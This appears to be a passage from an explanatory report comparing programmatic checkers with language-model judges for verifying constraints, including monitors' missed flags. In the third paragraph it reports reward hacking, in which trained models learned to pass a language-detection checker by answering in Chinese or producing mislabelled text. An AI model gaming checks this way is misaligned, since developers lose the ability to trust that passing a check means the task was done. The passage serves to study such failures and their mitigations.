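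These reports support the general point that the absence of a flag from a monitor is weak evidence of compliance. They don't show that failures in judging constraints carry over to monitoring agents, because nothing is trying to deceive a judge that overlooks a response's language.

### How much a program can solve

Programs can easily check language, length and many formats, so for many constraints a judge's missed violations are less of a worry. A developer who runs language identification on every answer doesn't need a judge to notice that a whole mortgage explanation is in English instead of the requested language. A bank can also have its payment software block any transfer without a recorded approval, which is better than detecting the transfer afterwards.

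Programs also tend to make less dangerous mistakes when they compare an answer with a known correct one. In one mathematics test that Gupta and Joshi describe, a program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones. A language model checking the same kind of answers accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones.

But a program checks only what its developers wrote it to check, and training can teach a model to pass the check without doing what they intended. Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rejected every answer a language-detection program labelled as English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another learned to write responses that the program mislabelled. M-Thinker's results point to a related problem, in which text passes a check on the whole response but fails a finer one.

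Developers can reduce this risk by checking smaller parts of a response and by testing the trained model with a program other than the one that supplied the reward. Neither helps with a rule such as "don't encourage a crime", which still needs a judge or a person. People find such cases difficult too, and some annotators in the ten-language exercise changed their labels when they saw the same prompt again.
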